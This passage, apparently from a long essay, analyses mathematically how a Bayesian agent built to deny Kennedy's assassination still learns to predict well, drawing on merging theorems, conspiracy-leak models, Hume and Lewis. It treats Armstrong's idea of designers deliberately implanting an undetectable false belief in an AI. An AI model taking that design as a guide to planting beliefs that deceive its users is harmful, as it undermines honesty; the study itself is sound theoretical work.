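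An agent can also be right nearly all the time without merging even weakly. Leike describes a forecaster that watches an endless run of ones and predicts each with certainty, except at increasingly rare moments when it gives a one a probability of only one half. A denier would do something similar if it believed that the conspirators toss a coin on the first, second, fourth, eighth and sixteenth anniversaries of the shooting, and so on, to decide whether to confess. Its predictions are perfect between these dates, and the share of days on which it is wrong shrinks towards zero. But unless it has another hypothesis to turn to, it makes the same mistake on every one of these anniversaries.

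### A limit on the total error

Merging theorems do not show how long the agent's predictions take to become normal again. Vovk lists this as a limitation of Blackwell and Dubins's result and writes that, as far as he knows, all results about predictions of the infinite future share it. Predictions of one observation at a time are easier to bound, and the inequality D(x) ≥ w × N(x) is enough to bound them.

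Score each agent by *logarithmic loss*. An agent that gave probability p to what it then observed loses −ln p. It loses nothing if it was certain and right, about 0.7 on a fair coin toss, and about 13.8 on something it had thought a million to one against. The probabilities an agent gives to successive observations multiply together to make the probability it gave to the whole sequence, so its losses add up to minus the logarithm of that probability. The denier's total loss therefore exceeds the normal agent's by

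ln N(x1, …, xn) − ln D(x1, …, xn) ≤ −ln w

The limit does not depend on n, the number of observations. The excess can never pass 69.1 for a prior of 10^-30 on the equivalent hypothesis, or 20.7 for a prior of 10^-9. These limits are slightly higher than necessary because they ignore q, the normal agent's own prior for the assassination. If q was one in a thousand, including it lowers the limits to about 62.2 and 13.8.

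The limit takes a simpler form if the equivalent hypothesis fully determines the observations. Suppose that before each observation the denier guesses whichever result it thinks most probable. If the guess is wrong, the result that did occur had a probability of at most one half, since it was no more probable than the guess. Each mistake therefore at least halves the probability the denier gave to the sequence so far. But that probability can never fall below w, because the equivalent hypothesis predicted every observation with certainty. The number of wrong guesses is therefore at most log2(1/w):

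| Prior of the equivalent hypothesis | Limit on excess logarithmic loss | Most wrong guesses possible |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-9 | 20.7 | 29 |
| 10^-30 | 69.1 | 99 |

The maximum number of wrong guesses depends on the logarithm of the prior, so making the prior 10^21 times smaller adds only 70 to that maximum. The normal agent has the same kind of limit. If its prior for the assassination is one in a thousand, it can guess wrong at most nine times.

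Real evidence is noisy, so even the normal agent will go on making mistakes. Leike gives a limit on the expected number of extra mistakes the denier makes, which grows with the square root of the number the normal agent expects to make. With a prior of 10^-30, the limit is about 880 extra mistakes if the normal agent expects to make 1,000, and about 24,000 if it expects to make a million. As a share of the normal agent's expected mistakes, the limit falls from 88 per cent to about 2.4 per cent. If each observation has only two possible results, and the normal agent is always at least 90 per cent sure of one of them, the denier's expected number of extra mistakes never exceeds about 170 in total.

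The number of times the two agents' forecasts differ noticeably is also limited. If the probabilities they give to a result differ by δ, the denier's expected extra loss on that observation is at least 2δ², according to Pinsker's inequality, a standard theorem in information theory. The expectation here uses the normal agent's probabilities. Because the denier's total expected extra loss is limited, the expected number of observations on which the two differ by ten percentage points or more is at most about 3,450 if w is 10^-30, or about 1,040 if w is 10^-9.

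### What the limit leaves open

A limit on the total error doesn't limit how late the errors can occur. Consider again the denier that expects its conspirators to toss a coin on whether to confess on the first, second, fourth and eighth anniversaries, and so on. Suppose it gives this conspiracy a prior of 10^-6 and a one-off miracle a prior of 10^-30. Each silent anniversary halves the probability of the conspiracy relative to the miracle, so the denier will give a confession a serious chance on about the first eighty of these dates. The eightieth falls 2^79, or about 6 × 10^23, years after the shooting. The denier's total error still stays within the limit.

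A few very surprising events can also use up most of the permitted loss. The denier whose priors are 10^-6 for the conspiracy with an unknown slip rate and 10^-9 for the flawless one has a maximum total loss of 20.7, if we again suppose that the flawless conspiracy fully determines the observations. Before the shooting it gave the news from Dallas a probability of about one in a million, so the news alone adds about 13.8 to its loss, two thirds of the maximum. All the films, documents and witnesses of the following decades can add no more than 6.9 in total, which allows at most nine further wrong guesses. If its only equivalent hypothesis were a one-off miracle with a prior of 10^-30, it could make up to 79 further wrong guesses.

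Most deniers will do better than this limit, because it has to cover even an agent that expects exposure at the worst possible moments. The denier with a uniform prior on the slip rate gives exposure a probability of one third after its first clean check, and less after each later one, so it never again guesses that the next check will expose the fakers. Its extra loss after n clean checks is ln(n + 1), or 6.9 after a thousand checks and 13.8 after a million. Over any realistic number of checks, the denier predicts well because of what it has learnt about the conspirators. The miracle, with its prior of 10^-30, still has almost no effect on the predictions, although only an equivalent hypothesis can stop the total loss from growing without limit.

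Logarithmic loss also doesn't measure how much a forecast matters. A wrong forecast about tomorrow's weather counts as much as one about the president's safety if the denier gave both outcomes the same probability. The denier's largest single error comes on the day of the shooting, when a good forecast would have been most useful, and accurate predictions about the archives thirty years later don't undo it.

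### Certain of finding the truth

Another well-known theorem seems to promise more than agreement about observations. Joseph Doob proved in 1949 that, under broad conditions, a Bayesian agent can be certain that its beliefs will converge on the truth. Gong, Kadane and colleagues (2021), in *Deceptive Credences*, state a version for hypotheses about an infinite sequence of observations. If P is the agent's own prior and H is such a hypothesis, then

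P(the agent's probability for H converges to 1 if H is true and to 0 if H is false) = 1

Blackwell and Dubins compared one agent with another, whereas Doob compared an agent with the truth but used the agent's own prior to measure how likely it was to succeed. The exceptions to his theorem have probability zero under that prior. They include the denied event, because the denier gives probability zero to every possible world in which somebody assassinated Kennedy. The denier can satisfy all the conditions of Doob's theorem and be certain that it will end up with the truth about Dallas, yet never move any closer to it. Liang warns that the theorem holds in the same trivial way for an agent that starts out certain that an unknown quantity is exactly zero, whatever the quantity's true value.

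Doob's theorem would not guarantee that even the normal agent learns what happened in Dallas. Versions of the theorem about the hidden cause of the observations, such as Liang's, require different causes to produce different distributions of observations. An assassination and an equivalent hypothesis produce the same distribution, so they do not meet this requirement. The normal agent favors the assassination over the one-off miracle by about 10^27 to one only because its priors were in that ratio, one in a thousand against 10^-30.

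Even for open-minded agents, the exceptions may not be negligible. Miller (2018), in *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem*, explains that when a model has finitely many unknown quantities, one can usually choose a prior that makes the exceptions negligible by an ordinary measure of size, such as length or volume. With infinitely many, the set of exceptions can be very large even for a prior that seems well chosen.

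In *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013), Gordon Belot argued that the convergence theorems count against Bayesianism as an account of rationality, because they require a kind of arrogance. An agent must be certain that it will succeed even when the sequences on which it would fail are "typical" in a topological sense, which does not depend on anybody's probabilities. *Failure of Calibration is Typical* (2013) contains a similar result about calibration, the property that events forecast at 70 per cent happen 70 per cent of the time. In the problem it considers, every Bayesian forecaster is certain of being calibrated in the long run but typically fails to be. The paper concedes that this is no special problem for a practical statistician, since long-run calibration is remote from practical questions.

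Adam Elga replied to Belot in 2016 that Bayesians can give up countable additivity, and that some agents who do then give their own failure a positive probability. Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart developed the idea in 2019, calling an agent "reasonably modest" if it gives its own failure a positive probability whenever the sequences on which it would fail are typical in Belot's sense.

Gong and colleagues answered that this is modesty in name only. They call a sequence *deceptive* if it makes the agent certain of a falsehood, and they note that such certainty feels the same as certainty of a truth. Some of Nielsen and Stewart's modest agents give a positive probability to meeting a deceptive sequence. But once the evidence has made such an agent certain of a hypothesis, it acts on that certainty, and its earlier admission that it might be deceived has no effect on its decisions about that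 hypothesis.

Their paper also contains a result that applies to agents much like the denier. Suppose an agent gives probability one to a possibly false hypothesis about the sequence, and positive probability to every finite stretch of observations. Then every sequence on which the hypothesis is false is deceptive. Their example is an agent that thinks the order of a series of coin tosses carries no information, and is therefore certain that the proportion of heads will approach some limit. If the proportion in fact swings up and down forever, no finite number of tosses can show this, and the agent remains certain of a limit that does not exist. Most Bayesian statisticians would happily use such a prior. The denier's certainty is of the same kind, but it is unusual because the rest of us have good evidence against it.

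Some of the same people had earlier proposed a different test of modesty in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* (Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues). They argued that Belot's standard is self-defeating because it requires extreme prior opinions about matters such as the long-run proportion of heads. They suggested that rival scientific opinions are modest if they respond to new facts in ways that resolve disputes, and they used a result of Blackwell and Dubins to make this precise. By that test, a denier with an equivalent hypothesis is modest about everything it could observe, since it and the normal agent will come to agree, but it fails over the assassination because no shared fact will ever resolve that dispute. The wider debate has moved on to how fast agents converge (for example, *Algorithmic Randomness, Effective Disintegrations, and Rates of Convergence to the Truth*, 2024) and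 to the exact role of countable additivity (*Almost-Uniform Bayesian Convergence to the Truth Is Not Characterized by Countable Additivity*, 2026).

Vovk objects that Blackwell and Dubins's theorem is also only about what a Bayesian believes. It implies that the normal agent expects agreement, but it doesn't guarantee agreement on the sequence that actually occurs. It also doesn't apply to two forecasters who each give zero probability to something the other allows. Vovk replaces the agents' beliefs with a betting game in which a sceptic bets against both forecasters at the odds they offer, never risking more than the initial stake. The sceptic has a strategy that guarantees that either the forecasts converge or the sceptic wins without limit against at least one forecaster, which discredits that forecaster.

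The same approach gives definite numbers for predictions one step ahead. Suppose the denier's and the normal agent's predictions differ by ten percentage points on each of 1,000 checks, and the sceptic starts with one dollar against each of them. The sceptic can then ensure that the two fortunes multiply to at least 22,000, so at least one of the dollars has grown to nearly $150. But these bets pay out only on observations, so the sceptic cannot profit from the denier's mistake about the assassination itself.

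Belot's and Vovk's objections do not apply to the limit on the denier's total loss. The limit follows from the inequality D(x) ≥ w × N(x), which holds for every possible sequence of observations, including those to which both agents gave a very low probability. To rely on it, we only need to know the size of the positive prior that the denier gave some equivalent hypothesis. We don't need to trust either agent's opinion of its own reliability.

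## When does a miracle become a better explanation than a conspiracy?

With the priors assumed so far, a sloppy conspiracy starts out 10^24 times more probable than a one-off miracle. A few thousand clean checks can make the miracle more probable if the agent is sure the conspirators slip at some fixed rate. If the agent has to learn the rate from the evidence, this takes about 10^24 checks, more than anyone could make. If the agent gives a flawless conspiracy a higher prior than a miracle, the miracle may never become more probable. Armstrong predicts that a denier who investigates thoroughly will end up believing in a miracle. That prediction therefore holds only for some deniers, and it also depends on what Armstrong means by a miracle.

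### One exception, many forgeries

A shooting in a public street leaves many traces. In Dallas these included films, bullet fragments, X-rays and the memories of a crowd. Conspirators who want to fake a shooting have to produce each trace separately, with a new chance of making a mistake each time, because forging a film doesn't change the X-rays or what bystanders remember.

Suppose instead that Oswald fired and missed, and that at the same instant an exception to the laws of nature gave the president the wounds and bullet fragments that a hit would have left. Ordinary causes explain everything afterwards. The cameras recorded what was in front of them, the doctors described the body they examined, and the newspapers reported what the doctors told them. The traces from before the shooting, such as the records of Oswald buying a rifle, also have an ordinary explanation, because he did buy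 one. The agent has to accept one enormously improbable event, but nothing else about the case is surprising given that event.

In symbols, let C be the conspiracy, M the miracle, and f_i the chance that the conspirators fake trace number i successfully, given that they succeeded with all the earlier ones. Then, leaving out ordinary uncertainties that affect both hypotheses equally,

P(C and n traces) = P(C) × f_1 × f_2 × … × f_n

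P(M and n traces) = P(M)

The second line does not depend on n, but the first keeps shrinking as the traces accumulate, unless the conspirators never fail or become reliable quickly enough.

Only independent traces of the event favor a miracle over a conspiracy. A thousand prints of one film count as a single trace, because one forgery could supply them all, while a film shot from the other side of the street adds another. The miracle also has to happen early enough to explain all the traces. If it only altered a film in the laboratory, the agent would need further miracles to explain the witnesses and the body, and each would lower the explanation's probability at least as much as another forgery would.

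### How long the conspiracy stays ahead

Take first an agent that is certain of the conspirators' slip rate, s. After n clean checks, the odds of conspiracy to miracle are

10^24 × (1 − s)^n

These odds become even after n = 24 ln 10 / −ln(1 − s) checks, where s is the slip rate. That is about 5,500 checks at a slip rate of 1 per cent and 525 at 10 per cent. The odds shift quickly around that point. At 1 per cent, they go from 1,000 to one on the conspiracy to 1,000 to one on the miracle in fewer than 1,400 checks.

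1000-Word Philosophy's *Conspiracy Theories* (2020) points out that a lack of leaks counts against a conspiracy theory when people have looked for leaks and failed to find them. With a fixed slip rate s, each failed search multiplies the odds on the conspiracy by 1 − s. Believers sometimes reply that a successful conspiracy would not leak, so the lack of leaks proves nothing. They can avoid the drop in the odds only by supposing that the conspirators are better at keeping secrets than they first seemed, which means giving up the fixed slip rate.

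An agent with a uniform prior on the slip rate makes this move automatically. Since it gives n clean checks in a row a probability of 1/(n + 1), the odds are

10^24 / (n + 1)

and the miracle takes the lead only after about 10^24 checks. An agent that had made a million checks every second since the Big Bang would not yet be halfway there. Its forecasts will long since have become almost normal, but it will explain the evidence by a conspiracy for as long as it exists.

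The gap between 5,500 and 10^24 comes almost entirely from the agent's opinion about very low slip rates. If the agent considers every slip rate from 1 per cent upwards equally likely but rules out anything lower, the odds become 10^24 × 0.99^n / (n + 1). The miracle then becomes more probable after about 4,660 checks, sooner than if the agent had been sure of 1 per cent. Between these extremes are agents that allow very low slip rates but consider them unlikely. If the prior density for the slip rate s is 2s, which falls to zero as s does, the probability of n clean checks is 2/[(n + 1)(n + 2)] and the miracle becomes more probable after about 1.4 × 10^12 checks. With a density of 3s², it takes about 180 million.

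| The agent's prior on the slip rate | Clean checks before the miracle leads |
|---|---|
| Certain that it is 10% | 525 |
| Certain that it is 1% | 5,500 |
| Uniform from 1% to 100% | 4,660 |
| Density 3s² from 0 to 100% | 1.8 × 10^8 |
| Density 2s from 0 to 100% | 1.4 × 10^12 |
| Uniform from 0 to 100% | 10^24 |

None of these agents gives any probability to a flawless conspiracy, one with a slip rate of exactly zero. An agent that gives it a prior of 10^-9 starts out treating it as 10^21 times more probable than the miracle, and clean checks never change that ratio. If the sloppy conspiracy has a slip rate of 1 per cent, the agent comes to favour the flawless conspiracy over it after about 690 clean checks, and further clean checks never lead it to favour the miracle.

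### Can the conspiracy become too big?

The flawless conspiracy can still become less probable than a miracle if the agent has to enlarge it to fit the evidence. A group that controlled the Dallas police and the FBI would not obviously control a Soviet archive, or a foreign laboratory that tests a bullet fragment decades later. If the agent's hypothesis included only American conspirators, it gave no reason to expect these sources to agree, so when they do, the agent has to suppose that others joined in. If each new institution had one chance in ten of joining, given those that had already joined, the conspiracy would lose its lead of 10^21 after 21 institutions.

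The philosopher Brian Keeley described this process in 1999. When investigators fail to find a conspiracy, its believers explain the failure by claiming the investigators are part of it, so the supposed conspiracy grows from a small group to larger and larger ones. Ross, in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, replies that some conspiracies can stay small by misleading the investigators instead of recruiting them. In one of his examples, a few CIA officers plan Kennedy's murder and a former director, Allen Dulles, steers the official inquiry away from them.

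That reply does not help the denier much. Ross's conspirators only have to hide who was behind a real shooting, while the denier's have to fake the shooting itself. Ross concedes that some conspiracies could not stay small, including one to invent the Holocaust, because the evidence for the Holocaust comes from too many independent governments, documents, physical remains and survivors. The denier's conspirators have to overcome the same kind of evidence, though on a smaller scale.

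The agent can still favour a conspiracy over a miracle in two ways. First, it can learn from the conspiracy's apparent success at recruiting. A group that has already won over twenty institutions is probably good at it, so its chance of winning over the twenty-first should be higher than one in ten, just as a long run of clean checks suggests a low slip rate. Second, the agent can give a prior from the start to a conspiracy that controls everything the agent will ever see. New evidence cannot force the agent to enlarge that hypothesis, so the miracle is the more probable explanation only if it had the higher prior.

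### How often do real conspiracies slip?

An attempt to measure how long people keep such secrets came from David Robert Grimes, a physicist working in cancer research. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, supposed that each of N conspirators has the same small chance p of exposing the secret in any year, whether on purpose or by accident. If N stays constant, his formula for the probability of exposure within t years is

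L = 1 − exp(−t × [1 − (1 − p)^N])

He estimated p from three exposed conspiracies, assuming that each had at least an even chance of exposure by the time it came to light.

| Exposed conspiracy | People involved, at most | Years | Estimated p |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the US National Security Agency's internet surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 × 10^-6 |
| Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 × 10^-6 |
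| Misleading forensic evidence from the FBI | 500 | 6 | 2.45 × 10^-4 |

Grimes then applied the lowest rate, which favours the conspirators, to several popular theories. A faked moon landing would have involved 411,000 people if everyone working for NASA in 1965 had known about it, and would have had a 95 per cent chance of exposure within 3.68 years.

A 95 per cent chance of exposure is far too low to make a miracle the better explanation. If the conspiracy stays unexposed, the odds in its favour fall by a factor of only 20, and the denier's odds favour conspiracy over miracle by a factor of 10^24. The next table applies the formula to those odds, treating each year without a leak as evidence and using the same priors for every group size.

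| Conspirators | Years to a 95% chance of exposure, lowest p | Years until the miracle leads, lowest p | Years until the miracle leads, highest p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7,327 | 135,000 | 2,280 |
| 1,000 | 734 | 13,500 | 254 |
| 10,000 | 75 | 1,380 | 60 |
| 411,000 | 3.7 | 68 | 55 |

Even if the denier thought that the assassination had been faked by as many people as worked for NASA at its peak, and nobody ever leaked, the miracle would not become the better explanation until 2031. With 1,000 conspirators and the lowest rate, it would take more than 13,000 years. The first figure in the table comes from Ross, who also calculated that 100 conspirators would have about a 4 per cent chance of being exposed in the century after Kennedy's death.

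These times leave out everything that outsiders do. Grimes counted only leaks from within, whereas Armstrong's agent examines films, archives and witnesses. It could make thousands of checks in a year, so an investigator should come to favor the miracle explanation much sooner than someone who only waits for a confession.

### Problems with the estimate

The formula uses the expression in square brackets as the average number of leaks per year. But the expression is the probability that at least one person leaks during a year, which cannot be more than 1, so the formula never allows an average of more than one leak a year. Even a conspiracy of the entire human race would therefore need three years to reach a 95 per cent chance of exposure. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, used the same formula but counted in weeks, and found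 that a conspiracy of drug companies with 886,640 employees would reach a 95 per cent chance in 45 weeks. Counting in years would have given about three years for the same people. Using the average number of leaks, N × p, removes the dependence on the unit of time. It cuts the time to a 95 per cent chance of exposure for the faked moon landing to about 1.8 years, and a miracle would then have become a better explanation than a conspiracy of that size in 1996. The figures for small groups hardly change.

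Readers found a different mistake within days of the 2016 paper's publication. Grimes had also considered one-time conspiracies whose members gradually die, and his graphs showed the total probability of exposure rising and then falling. A reader posting as nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, compared this to dead patients coming back to life, because a conspiracy that has been exposed cannot become secret again. The paper had applied a formula for a constant rate of leaks to a rate that changes. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) replaced the product of time and rate with an integral over time:

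L = 1 − exp(−∫ [1 − (1 − p)^N(t)] dt)

The correction did not change the results for a constant number of conspirators, including the 3.68 years for the moon landing, but it did change the limit for hiding a single event. The number of people at which the risk of exposure passes 5 per cent rose from about 650 in the original paper to about 1,328 for a period of ten years in the correction.

The data are a more serious weakness. Hagen argues in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (*Episteme*, 2022) that we cannot learn how often conspiracies fail by studying only those that did. Nobody can count the ones that are still secret, a point Hagen credits to the philosopher David Coady. Grimes acknowledged that this might make his value of p too high, but thought his generous assumptions about everything else more than made up for it.

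Whether the miracle becomes more probable than a conspiracy after 5,500 checks or 10^24 depends on how much probability the denier gives to slip rates close to zero. Conspiracies with such low slip rates rarely become known, so the cases that matter most to the denier are usually missing. The denier could learn a lot about ordinary conspirators from three exposed conspiracies, or three hundred, without learning how common near-perfect ones are.

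Hagen also objects that the size of an institution is a poor guide to how many people know its secrets. Perhaps only a few hundred people at NASA could have revealed a faked landing. With 300 conspirators and Grimes's lowest rate, the probability of exposure would take about 2,400 years to reach 95 per cent. But the same objection applies to the cases Grimes used to estimate the rate. If only 300 of the National Security Agency's 30,000 staff had known about PRISM, each of them must have been about 100 times more likely to expose it than Grimes assumed. At that rate, the probability of exposure with 300 people at NASA would reach 95 per cent in about 26 years. The errors from overestimating the size of both groups therefore partly cancel out.

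Hagen also complains that Grimes dated the Tuskegee conspiracy from 1947, when doctors knew that penicillin could cure the men, although officials had been deceiving the men since 1932. Correcting this makes less difference than Hagen suggests. Counting all 40 years lowers the estimate of p to about 2.6 × 10^-6 and raises the estimated time before a faked moon landing would be exposed from 3.7 years to about 4.6. Hagen calls the 40 years a simple proof that the analysis fails, because several thousand people kept a secret that long. But Grimes's formula, with his lowest rate, gives 6,700 people about a one in three chance of keeping a secret for 40 years. The example therefore counts against Grimes's statement that conspiracies of 1,000 or more people "quickly become untenable", but not against his formula.

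The objection that leaks often have no effect is harder to answer. Grimes assumed that a single leak ends a conspiracy. Hagen points out that in 2006 an AT&T technician, Mark Klein, described the National Security Agency's access to internet traffic, seven years before Edward Snowden supplied convincing documents. Several people have also made statements that seem to implicate them in Kennedy's death, without changing the official account. A denier could interpret such a statement as a slip, a lie or a decoy. If slips are this ambiguous, a search that finds none is weaker evidence against a conspiracy than the calculations above assume, and it takes longer for a miracle to become the more probable explanation.

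### What a miracle costs

The calculations so far have assumed a prior of 10^-30 for the miracle. But two different things could count as a miracle, and one is far less probable than the other.

A miracle could be a chance event that the known laws of physics allow. The molecules in a box of gas move at random, so they could all be in the left half at once. For 10^22 molecules, the number in a little under half a litre of air, the probability is 2 to the power −10^22, or about 10 to the power −3 × 10^21. A head exploding through the random motion of its own molecules would be even less likely. The chance that an amount of heat E turns into organised motion at temperature T is roughly exp(−E/kT), where k is Boltzmann's constant. For an assumed 1,000 joules at body temperature, that is about 10 to the power −10^23.

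A miracle could also be an exception to the laws themselves. The agent then supposes that the true laws are the familiar ones plus a clause specifying what happens at one place and time. Under a prior of the kind Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s, each extra bit needed to describe a hypothesis halves its probability, so adding a 300-bit clause multiplies the probability by 2^-300, or about 10^-90.

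Three hundred bits are enough to describe a fairly detailed miracle. About 82 bits can pick out one cubic centimetre of the lowest ten kilometres of the atmosphere, and another 42 can pick out one millisecond in a century. That leaves 176 bits to describe what happens. The prior of 10^-30 corresponds to only about 100 bits, too few even to specify the place and time in this way. That prior is reasonable only if the agent has a shorter way to describe them, such as "the president's head when Oswald fires".

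| Miracle | Prior | Clean checks before it leads, slip rate 1% | Clean checks before it leads, uniform prior on the slip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off miracle as assumed so far | 10^-30 | 5,500 | 10^24 |
| Exception that takes 300 bits to describe | 10^-90 | 19,200 | 10^84 |
| Chance event as rare as the one in the gas | 2^(−10^22) | 7 × 10^23 | about 2^(10^22) |

If conspirators slip at a fixed rate, an exception to the laws of nature that is 10^60 times less probable needs only about three and a half times as many checks to become a better explanation than a conspiracy. No investigation that anyone could carry out would include enough checks to do the same for a chance event within those laws. Even conspirators who slip on average once in every hundred checks are far more likely to pass a million checks in a row than the molecules are to line up by chance.

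Armstrong's essay contains both kinds of miracle. The agent's first miracle is that the president's head exploded from "unrelated natural causes", which sounds like a chance event within known physics. The miracle it settles on is unrepeatable and physically undetectable, which fits an exception to the laws of physics better. Armstrong puts the conspiracy before the miracle, and that order works only if the miracle is an exception. An agent that gives exceptions a prior of zero, perhaps because its designers built those laws into it, will keep believing in the conspiracy. A chance event would still be an equivalent hypothesis for this agent and so would limit its total number of wrong guesses, but only to 10^22.

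A less exotic accident could make the miracle unnecessary. If a bodyguard's gun went off by mistake, that would not be an assassination, and even with a prior of one in ten billion it would start 10^20 times more probable than the one-off miracle. It would also explain most of the evidence, though the agent would still have to account for any bullet that matched Oswald's rifle. An agent certain only that nobody murdered the president might well conclude that his death was an accident. Armstrong says his agent rejects the "non-zero gunmen theory", which rules out this explanation if the phrase covers accidental shots as well.

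### One miracle or many?

In a reply to a commenter, Armstrong wrote that a little investigation leads the agent to believe in extremely efficient government conspiracies, a lot of investigation leads it to believe in miracles in general, and a massive investigation leads it to believe in one specific miracle.

The last step follows from the way the agent estimates how common miracles are. Suppose it accepts that a miracle happened in Dallas, has examined N other cases without finding one, and started with a uniform prior on the rate of miracles. It has seen one miracle in N + 1 cases, and the same kind of calculation that gave 1/(n + 2) for the conspirators' next slip now gives the probability of a miracle in the next case as

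2 / (N + 3)

With no other cases to go on, the agent would give the next one a two-thirds probability of being a miracle. That probability falls to about two in 1,000 after 1,000 ordinary cases, and to about two in a million after a million.

The agent also becomes less confident that miracles occur at any general rate. If r is that rate, the probability of a miracle in Dallas and none in the N other cases is

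∫ r (1 − r)^N dr = 1 / [(N + 1)(N + 2)]

with the integral running from 0 to 1. The one-off miracle predicted exactly this pattern, so it gains on the general hypothesis roughly as the square of N. It starts a long way behind, since "miracles happen now and then" takes far fewer bits to describe than a miracle at a particular place and time. If the general hypothesis had a prior of 10^-12, the two would be level after about a billion ordinary cases.

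Whether the agent ever comes to believe in miracles generally depends on what it counts as a case. The order of the cases doesn't affect the calculation, so cases from before the shooting count too. An agent that had made one observation a second for 32 years would already have its billion cases, and the general hypothesis would never be more probable than the one-off miracle. To reach Armstrong's middle stage, the agent has to treat Dallas as a different sort of case from the falling apples and boiling kettles it saw before. If it counts only shootings of American presidents who then died, it has three others to compare, Lincoln, Garfield and McKinley. It would then give the next such death a one in three chance of being a miracle, and would need almost 2,000 ordinary deaths of this kind to bring that chance below one in a thousand.

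### Hume's lesser miracle

In "Of Miracles", a chapter of his *Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748), the philosopher David Hume gave a rule for choosing between improbable explanations. If someone tells him that a dead man has come back to life, he asks which is more likely, that the person is lying or mistaken, or that it really happened. He weighs one miracle against the other and will "always reject the greater miracle". In Bayesian terms, he compares each explanation's prior probability times its likelihood, as Armstrong's agent does when it abandons a perfect conspiracy as its explanation and accepts a miracle instead.

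Hume imagined that all historians of England agreed that Queen Elizabeth died on 1 January 1600, that her doctors and the whole court saw her body, and that she came back a month after her burial and ruled for three more years. He wrote that so much agreement would surprise him, but he would still conclude that somebody had faked the death. He thought dishonesty and foolishness so common that he would accept almost any combination of them before a violation of the laws of nature. His position is close to that of the agent that gives a flawless conspiracy a higher prior than any miracle, and so never concludes that a miracle happened.

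Hume did not apply this to every kind of extraordinary event. If writers in all languages agreed that the whole Earth had been dark for eight days from the same date, and travellers brought back the same tradition from every country, he would believe it. No single court could have organised witnesses spread across the world. This agrees with the calculation for independent traces, in which the conspiracy becomes less probable with each trace it would have to fake. Hume also gave religion as a reason for the difference, because he thought people had so often been deceived by religious stories of miracles that a new one should make us suspect fraud.

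*The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up* (Robbins, 2017) reports that Anne Atkins used Grimes's paper on BBC radio as evidence for the resurrection of Christ. The argument is that so many people were witnesses that a conspiracy to hide the truth could not have lasted two thousand years. But ruling out a conspiracy supports a miracle only to the extent that no other explanation remains. A historian who doubts the resurrection can suggest honest mistakes, or stories that grew as people retold them, and ruling out a conspiracy makes these more probable too.

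The denier's version of the argument is valid given its priors, because the denier has already excluded the ordinary explanation of the evidence from Dallas. A normal agent that makes the same 5,500 clean checks moves almost all of the conspiracy's remaining probability to the assassination instead.

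## Why does the false belief persist when the predictions are right?

Each observation is as probable given the assassination as it is given the one-off miracle, so no observation can favour one over the other. This would be true even if the agent's prior for the assassination were positive, so an agent with a tiny positive prior can remain almost as confident in the false belief as one with a prior of zero.

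### Equal predictions, fixed odds

Write H0 for the assassination, M for the one-off miracle and E for all the evidence so far. Dividing Bayes' rule for H0 by Bayes' rule for M cancels P(E) and leaves

P(H0 | E) / P(M | E) = [P(H0) / P(M)] × [P(E | H0) / P(E | M)]

Because M is an equivalent hypothesis, the last fraction is always 1, so the evidence leaves the odds unchanged.

Suppose an agent gives the assassination a prior of 10^-40 instead of zero, and the miracle the usual 10^-30. The odds are then 10^10 to 1 in favor of the miracle over the assassination, and they never change. The agent's probability for the assassination rises as its conspiracy theories fail, but it levels off at about 10^-10.

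An agent with a prior of 10^-20 for the assassination eventually comes to believe that it happened. The agent favours the assassination over the miracle by 10^10 to one from the start, so it only has to discredit the conspiracy. If the conspirators have a fixed slip rate of 1 per cent, that takes about 3,200 checks that find no slip. If the agent instead has a uniform prior on the slip rate, it takes about 10^14 such checks, or three million years at one check a second.

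These agents have only one equivalent hypothesis. In general, once the evidence has eliminated every hypothesis that predicts something different, the probability of the assassination approaches

P(H0) / [P(H0) + the total prior of all equivalent hypotheses]

The table shows how much this depends on a flawless conspiracy.

| Prior of the assassination | Final probability if the only equivalent hypothesis is the miracle (10^-30) | Final probability if the agent also allows a flawless conspiracy (10^-9) |
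|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10^-40 | 10^-10 | 10^-31 |
| 10^-30 | 1/2 | 10^-21 |
| 10^-20 | 1 − 10^-10 | 10^-11 |
| 10^-3 (the normal agent) | 1 − 10^-27 | 1 − 10^-6 |

A very small prior for the assassination still differs from a zero prior if the miracle's predictions only nearly match the assassination's. Suppose the miracle gave each observation 99.9 per cent of the probability that the assassination gave it. An agent that began by giving the assassination a probability of 10^-40 would think the two equally likely after about 92,000 observations, and would then come to believe in the assassination. An agent with a zero prior would also abandon this miracle, but only for another explanation without an assassin.

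### Two pasts with the same future

Armstrong called the miracle a *scrambling point*, a break in causation at which two different pasts lead to the same future. In one past somebody assassinated Kennedy, in the other nobody did, and in the future they share everything looks as if somebody did. The denier's false belief changes its view of what happened before the scrambling point but not its expectations about what comes after. Armstrong thought that a denier would eventually find such a point as long as the world is "complex and stochastic enough". (He also wanted designers to build scrambling points on purpose, which a later section discusses.)

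How large an exception to the laws of nature would it take to join two different pasts? Lewis (1979) discussed a very similar question in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, where he tried to explain why we readily say that the future would be different if the present were different, but rarely say the same about the past. He supposed that the laws are deterministic and that President Nixon never pressed the button for a nuclear attack, then considered what would have happened if Nixon had pressed it.

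A history in which Nixon presses the button can match the real one exactly until just before that moment, when a tiny miracle, such as a few extra neurons firing in his brain, makes the two diverge. A second small miracle could stop the signal on its way to the rockets, but Nixon's fingerprint would still be on the button and the click would still be on his tape. The wire would be slightly warmer, and light carrying an image of his finger would already have left through the window. Making the later history exactly like the real one would mean removing every trace, and different kinds of trace require different violations of the laws of nature. Lewis concluded that two histories can separate through one small miracle but can rejoin only through many.

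He put this down to what he called an asymmetry of overdetermination. An event usually has only one or two sets of earlier conditions that were each enough to bring it about, but many separate combinations of the traces it leaves would each be enough, given the laws, to establish that it happened. A miracle that joins two pasts has to break the link between the event and every one of these combinations.

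Lewis's argument applies to the denier's miracle because the miracle joins two pasts. It explains why the miracle has to happen early, before the traces multiply. A later miracle could require many separate exceptions to the laws of nature, and ten unrelated exceptions that each take 300 bits to describe would have a combined prior of about 10^-903.

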